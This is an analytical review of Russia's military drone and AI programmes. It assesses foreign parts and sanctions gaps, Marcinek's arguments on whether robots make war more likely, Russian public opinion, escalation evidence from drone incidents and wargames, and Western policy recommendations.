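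| Hayes | All documented parts in Russian missiles and drones, by brand | One third American |
| KSE Institute | Foreign parts in drones | Two thirds American |
| Defence Blog | Russia's electronics, by source of supply | About 90% from China |

The same chip can support both conclusions. An American company may design it, a factory in a third country make it, and a Hong Kong distributor sell it to Russia. It is then an American part when counted by brand and a purchase from China when counted by supplier. Several manufacturers also confirmed to the investigators that some chips with American markings are counterfeits.

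Counting only processors leaves out motors and batteries, many of which are Chinese. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just X-rayed Russia's $100,000 drone* (2026) describes a reconnaissance drone with AI target detection whose cameras and motors came from China. StateWatch found that ground robots depend critically on Chinese parts, many of which are also used in flying drones. NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, acknowledges the many Western parts in Russian drones but concludes that Russia's plans for mass production would fail without Chinese suppliers. Chinese supply matters most to the number of drones Russia can build, while how well they interpret images depends most on American designs.

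### What sanctions stopped, made dearer and missed

Export controls, the legal limits on selling listed goods and technology to a country, ended much of Russia's direct trade with the West. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after the invasion. Sanctions also contributed to Kronshtadt's troubles, because its large drones needed foreign parts and years of development. Chatham House (2025) concluded that sanctions and the demands of the war had damaged Russia's military-scientific base, although industry had partly adapted. Marcinek and Han's forecast that sanctions would harm the inputs to innovation was therefore right, but the harm was mainly to complex projects, and small drones made from ordinary commercial parts were largely unaffected.

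Their forecast of covert supply has proved accurate. JSC Morion, a Russian electronics maker under American and European sanctions, still gets goods from Europe, North America and Asia through a company in China. Most of the middlemen that Conflict Armament Research traced were ordinary traders with no direct link to the Russian state. By 2024, India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. Its exports to Russia included servers with Nvidia chips worth $300 million, some of which went through pharmaceutical companies.

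Such detours presumably raise prices, because each trader takes a cut, but it is unclear by how much. They do not always cause long delays. Investigators found a part made in China in January 2023 in an Iranian Shahed that Ukraine recovered that April.

Sanctions may also have pushed Russia to make more of its own electronics for missiles. In a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 but 94 percent of those dated 2024. However, one missile isn't enough to establish a trend, and foreign parts may take longer to arrive, which would make the newest parts disproportionately Russian. The Shahed-type drones show no similar change.

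Marcinek and Han were also right to expect closer cooperation with China. KB Navis turned to Chinese suppliers when its European purchases ended, and Huawei works with Russian universities and technology companies. In February 2024 Russian and Chinese officials discussed the military use of AI. But China has mainly contributed access to parts, and there is much less public evidence of the two countries designing weapons together. For drones, Iran's technology transfer was more important. Iran supplied the Shahed and helped Russia set up its own production. Marcinek and Han's summary does not include this partnership among its main forecasts.

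The controls had many gaps from the start. Manufacturers often told investigators that their parts had needed no export licence at the time of sale. Western governments later drew up a common list of sensitive goods, which covers more than 90 percent of the parts in the Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons that Conflict Armament Research checked against it. Regulators still have trouble tracing ordinary electronics through several resellers. Some importers also disguise what they buy, as the maker of the Bogomol ground robot did when it declared some of its Chinese shipments as "quadcopter spare parts".

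Sanctions on individual companies have also lagged behind the industry. Of the 20 ground-robot manufacturers that StateWatch identified, 10 were under American sanctions and only 3 under European ones. Most of the sanctioned companies were old state arms plants whose robots never reached the front or saw little use there. The makers of the Kurier, Varan and Omich, which Russia uses in large numbers, were under no sanctions.

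## Whether robots make war more likely, and the advice to the United States and NATO

In the dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, Marcinek concluded that advances in autonomous weapons may make war more likely, because they would give any rival of the United States, not just Russia, slightly more reason to attack other countries.

### A war over a third country

Marcinek models a major power deciding whether to attack a third country that the other major power, the United States, might defend. Autonomous weapons could encourage an attack by increasing the attacker's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of the war or raising the political benefits of fighting. Marcinek considers each of these effects uncertain and expects each to change the attacker's incentives only slightly.

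A small change can still be decisive, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the attacker values victory at 100 points. It has a 70 percent chance of winning if the United States stays out and a 30 percent chance if the United States intervenes, and it thinks the two are equally likely. Attacking therefore brings it 50 points on average, half of 70 plus half of 30. If it expects losses worth 52 points from the war, it does not attack.

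| Illustration (not Marcinek's own figures) | Expected gain | Cost of war | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 52 | Holds back |
| Robots raise its chance of winning to 80% if the US stays out | 55 | 52 | Attacks |
| Robots make the war cheaper | 50 | 48 | Attacks |
| Fighting brings 5 points of political benefit, win or lose | 55 | 52 | Attacks |
| War is cheaper, but the chance of US intervention rises to 60% | 46 | 48 | Holds back |
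| War is cheaper, but its chance of beating the US falls to 20% | 45 | 48 | Holds back |

The attacker changes its mind so easily because it was already close to attacking. If losses from the war came to 80 points, none of these changes would affect its decision. Robots are therefore most dangerous in disputes already close to war.

Marcinek advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chances of winning and lowers the cost of mobilization, which means getting forces ready and moving them to where they may have to fight. Cheaper mobilization gives an attacker more reason to believe that American forces will come, as the fifth row of the table shows. The last row shows the effect of better American odds of winning.

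The dissertation gives less priority to lowering the cost of the fighting itself for the United States. The example does not show why, since lower fighting costs should also make the United States more willing to intervene. One plausible reason is that mobilization happens while the attacker can still back down, but savings on fighting come only after deterrence has failed. The attacker might also copy the technology. If its own cost then fell from 48 to 44, a 60 percent chance of American intervention would no longer be enough to deter it.

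Others at RAND have since supported part of this advice. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could help American forces deter or defeat a major power with a bigger army. Getting them into service is difficult, though, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks the Pentagon has to overcome.

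Low-risk mobilization also has a drawback, because it reveals little about a country's resolve. Gartzke (2019) similarly argues in *Blood and robots* that a battle between robot armies shows who has the better machines, but not how much either side is prepared to suffer, unless the machines are expensive relative to what is at stake. An attacker might conclude that the United States would sacrifice robots, but not soldiers, for the third country.

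*The strategy and technology of conflict* analyses a simple bargaining game and finds that lowering the cost of conflict can make it either more or less likely, depending on the starting point. The table cannot show this because only the attacker makes a choice in it. In reality, the third country might arm itself or make concessions when it sees that war has become less costly for its neighbour. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses the same simplification, with one attacker facing a coalition whose response follows fixed rules. It reaches the expected result that deterrence works in more cases when war costs the attacker more.

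### What moves Russian opinion

The political benefits of fighting depend partly on public support. Marcinek found that using robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for an intervention, and that moral arguments influenced respondents most. The result for robots is evidence against the idea that sending them instead of soldiers would make an intervention more popular. That effect would be expected if the Carnegie Endowment (2016) was right that, after the operations in Crimea, the Donbas and Syria, modern war appealed to Russians largely because their own side had not suffered significant losses.

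The lack of a significant effect does not prove there was no effect. Suppose a survey asks 500 people about an intervention with robots and another 500 about the same intervention with soldiers. If about half of each group approve, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so the survey could miss a real effect of three or four. The result may also depend on the scenario. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that many earlier experiments used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval of the weapons.

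Russians may also hide their opinions. Belianin and Tkachenko (2026), in *Experimental measurement of polarization in attitudes towards war*, write that attitudes to the war in Ukraine are hard to measure because the subject is sensitive and an answer could have personal consequences. They plan to measure the views of 2,500 Russians indirectly by asking about hypothetical actions. If fear makes people approve of any intervention an interviewer describes, robots cannot raise approval in the existing survey much further. That survey also predates most of the drone war.

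The finding about moral arguments has more support from other research. Smetana's *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* found that Russians' moral values were associated with their support for strikes in a conflict with NATO. Their main worries were civilian casualties and the suffering of victims, whether the strike was nuclear or conventional. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup's *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (2023) reports an experiment conducted a year before the full-scale invasion. It found that the government's messages could persuade ordinary Russians to support an invasion. This suggests that a government may not need robots to make a war popular if it can justify the war convincingly.

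These results weaken a common argument against autonomous weapons, at least for Russia. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that endless war could become politically feasible for aggressors without human losses. Marcinek's survey gives little sign that robots would remove a public restraint on the Kremlin. But losses can restrain a government in other ways, such as by leaving it short of soldiers.

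### More clashes, less escalation

Even if robots encourage countries to use force, they may make each clash less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, argued that leaders send drones more readily than crewed aircraft but react more calmly to losing a drone. Drones can also gather information that corrects a leader's mistaken fears and helps forces choose their targets more carefully.

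Russia, for example, reacted much less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed jet. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. The pilot's death was probably not the only reason for the difference, since a government can disown a drone more easily than a jet.

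Lin-Greenberg also tested the idea in wargames. Teams of people with military experience planned an American response after a fictional country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect.

This is compatible with Marcinek's conclusion, because Marcinek asks whether a war starts, while Lin-Greenberg asks mainly what happens after a clash. The overall danger depends on both. If ten clashes between crewed aircraft each had a 4 percent chance of leading to a wider war, the chance that at least one would do so is about 34 percent. If drones cut the risk to 1 percent per clash but tripled the number of clashes, the overall chance would fall to 26 percent. With six times as many clashes, it would rise to 45 percent.

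Lin-Greenberg calls this problem a "moral hazard", because leaders who think drones are cheap may get into more confrontations. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

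Gartzke is more pessimistic. He expects that if robots reduce the losses from fighting, conflicts would become more frequent but settle fewer disputes, because the loser of a robot battle would not have suffered enough to give in. An army that wants to force a concession would then have more reason to attack civilians.

Most of the evidence for restraint comes from drones that people control. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question, and an earlier wargame gives reason for concern. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong and colleagues, describes the game, in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems.

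The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, describes how the game escalated. China followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned cargo ship and shot down unmanned submarine-hunting aircraft. These attacks killed nobody and may have seemed low-risk, but the United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at their fleets.

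RAND's researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at the front are machines, and most likely when those roles are reversed. Russia still has a mass army, so letting software make many more of the decisions would move it towards the more dangerous arrangement. But in the game, the American and Japanese players lost the initiative to China because they relied on human decisions.

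The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. This could count against Marcinek's advice if the United States makes mobilization cheaper by sending robots instead of troops. However, the researchers also found that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment to allies. One wargame cannot settle the question, because other players might have chosen differently.

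### Slowing Russia down

In 2023, Marcinek and Han advised Western governments to deprive Russia's programme of people and parts, and to prepare for the possibility that it would succeed anyway.

The summary of Marcinek and Han's report recommends "immigration policies to prevent brain drain" as a way to hinder Russia. Re: Russia takes this to mean that the West should encourage Russian engineers to leave, which fits that aim, since helping Russia keep them would not hinder it. The summary also mentions that Moscow is already using "sticks and carrots" to keep its specialists.

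An engineer who emigrates takes years of training out of Russia and may use it in the West. Russia will also have fewer young people to replace those who leave. The Atlantic Council's *A Russia without Russians* (2024) cites United Nations scenarios in which the population falls from 146 million to between 74 and 112 million by 2100. The main burden on the receiving countries is vetting applicants, since some could be spies.

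The engineers who most want to leave Russia may not be the ones building weapons. Volunteers designed the Molniya drone and the Kurier ground robot to help the war effort, and the offer of a work visa probably would not have persuaded many of them to leave. Western governments have also not consistently followed the advice, because their visa restrictions make it harder for young specialists to leave.

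Re: Russia's account also includes advice to limit scientific cooperation with Russians in AI and robotics. Joint projects with Western universities had already stopped after the invasion, so in practice the advice meant not resuming them.

Cutting scientific ties works against encouraging emigration, because joint projects are one way for Russian scientists to meet future employers abroad. It also means Western researchers know less about what Russian laboratories are doing. Russia can look for other partners, and T-invariant (2026), in a policy paper on Russian science, describes a reorientation towards the East. Russian developers can also download open-weight models without a Western partner. A narrower rule that stopped joint work with military institutes but let individual scientists move abroad would avoid some of these problems.

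Western governments have done more to keep parts from reaching Russia. Marcinek and Han wanted stricter enforcement of export controls, including action against resale through China and Southeast Asia. If smugglers have to use more middlemen, Russia should have to pay more and wait longer for parts. Stricter enforcement also requires Western companies to investigate their customers' customers, and governments to put pressure on countries whose cooperation they need on other matters.

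The strongest objection to enforcing export controls is that Russia's most successful drones use ordinary commercial chips, which regulators cannot track through every shop and reseller. Enforcement still has some value. Marcinek and Han hoped it would limit "qualitatively new capabilities", and the controls have indeed hurt complex projects more than small drones. Western governments have since agreed on a common list of sensitive goods, but their sanctions have missed the makers of several widely used ground robots. An obvious next step would be to choose sanctions targets based on which systems appear at the front.

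To help with enforcement, Marcinek and Han recommended that American intelligence agencies study how the Soviet Union stole designs and smuggled equipment. This would cost little, and some of the old methods, such as front companies and purchases through third countries, are still useful to Russia. But most of the known middlemen are ordinary traders, and an agency that looked mainly for Soviet-style spy networks would miss them. Agencies would probably keep such a study secret, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether they followed the advice.

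### Preparing for Russian success

Marcinek and Han wanted more research into where Russia might see "windows of opportunity" to use any pockets of excellence it developed. These could arise wherever Russia finds a weakness its opponents have overlooked. Chatham House describes exploiting such weaknesses as a core part of Russian strategy, in which Moscow uses surprise, deception and new weapons against stronger adversaries while keeping its own costs low.

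A large alliance has too many possible weaknesses to fix them all, and analysts may prepare for the wrong one. But drone flights into NATO airspace are a good candidate to prepare for, because they cost Russia little, can force NATO to use expensive weapons, and are unlikely to provoke the response that an attack by crewed aircraft would.

Sharing counter-drone technology with allies would help close that window. It also fits the dissertation's model, because it can protect the third country even if the United States stays out. In the example with the cheaper war, suppose shared defences cut the attacker's chance of beating the third country alone from 70 to 60 percent. Its expected gain falls from 50 to 45 points, below the cost of 48. It therefore does not attack, even though the likelihood of American intervention has not changed.

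NATO has taken some steps in this direction. On 18 November 2025 it held a live-fire demonstration in Nowa Dęba, Poland, that included Merops, an AI-powered system that launches small interceptors at drones. A demonstration falls far short of supplying enough interceptors for the whole eastern border. Sharing equipment also risks letting Russia capture it and learn how to defeat it. Even without capturing any, Russia has already begun countering Ukraine's cheap interceptors with faster drones, so allies would have to keep exchanging software updates and battlefield data after sharing the original equipment.
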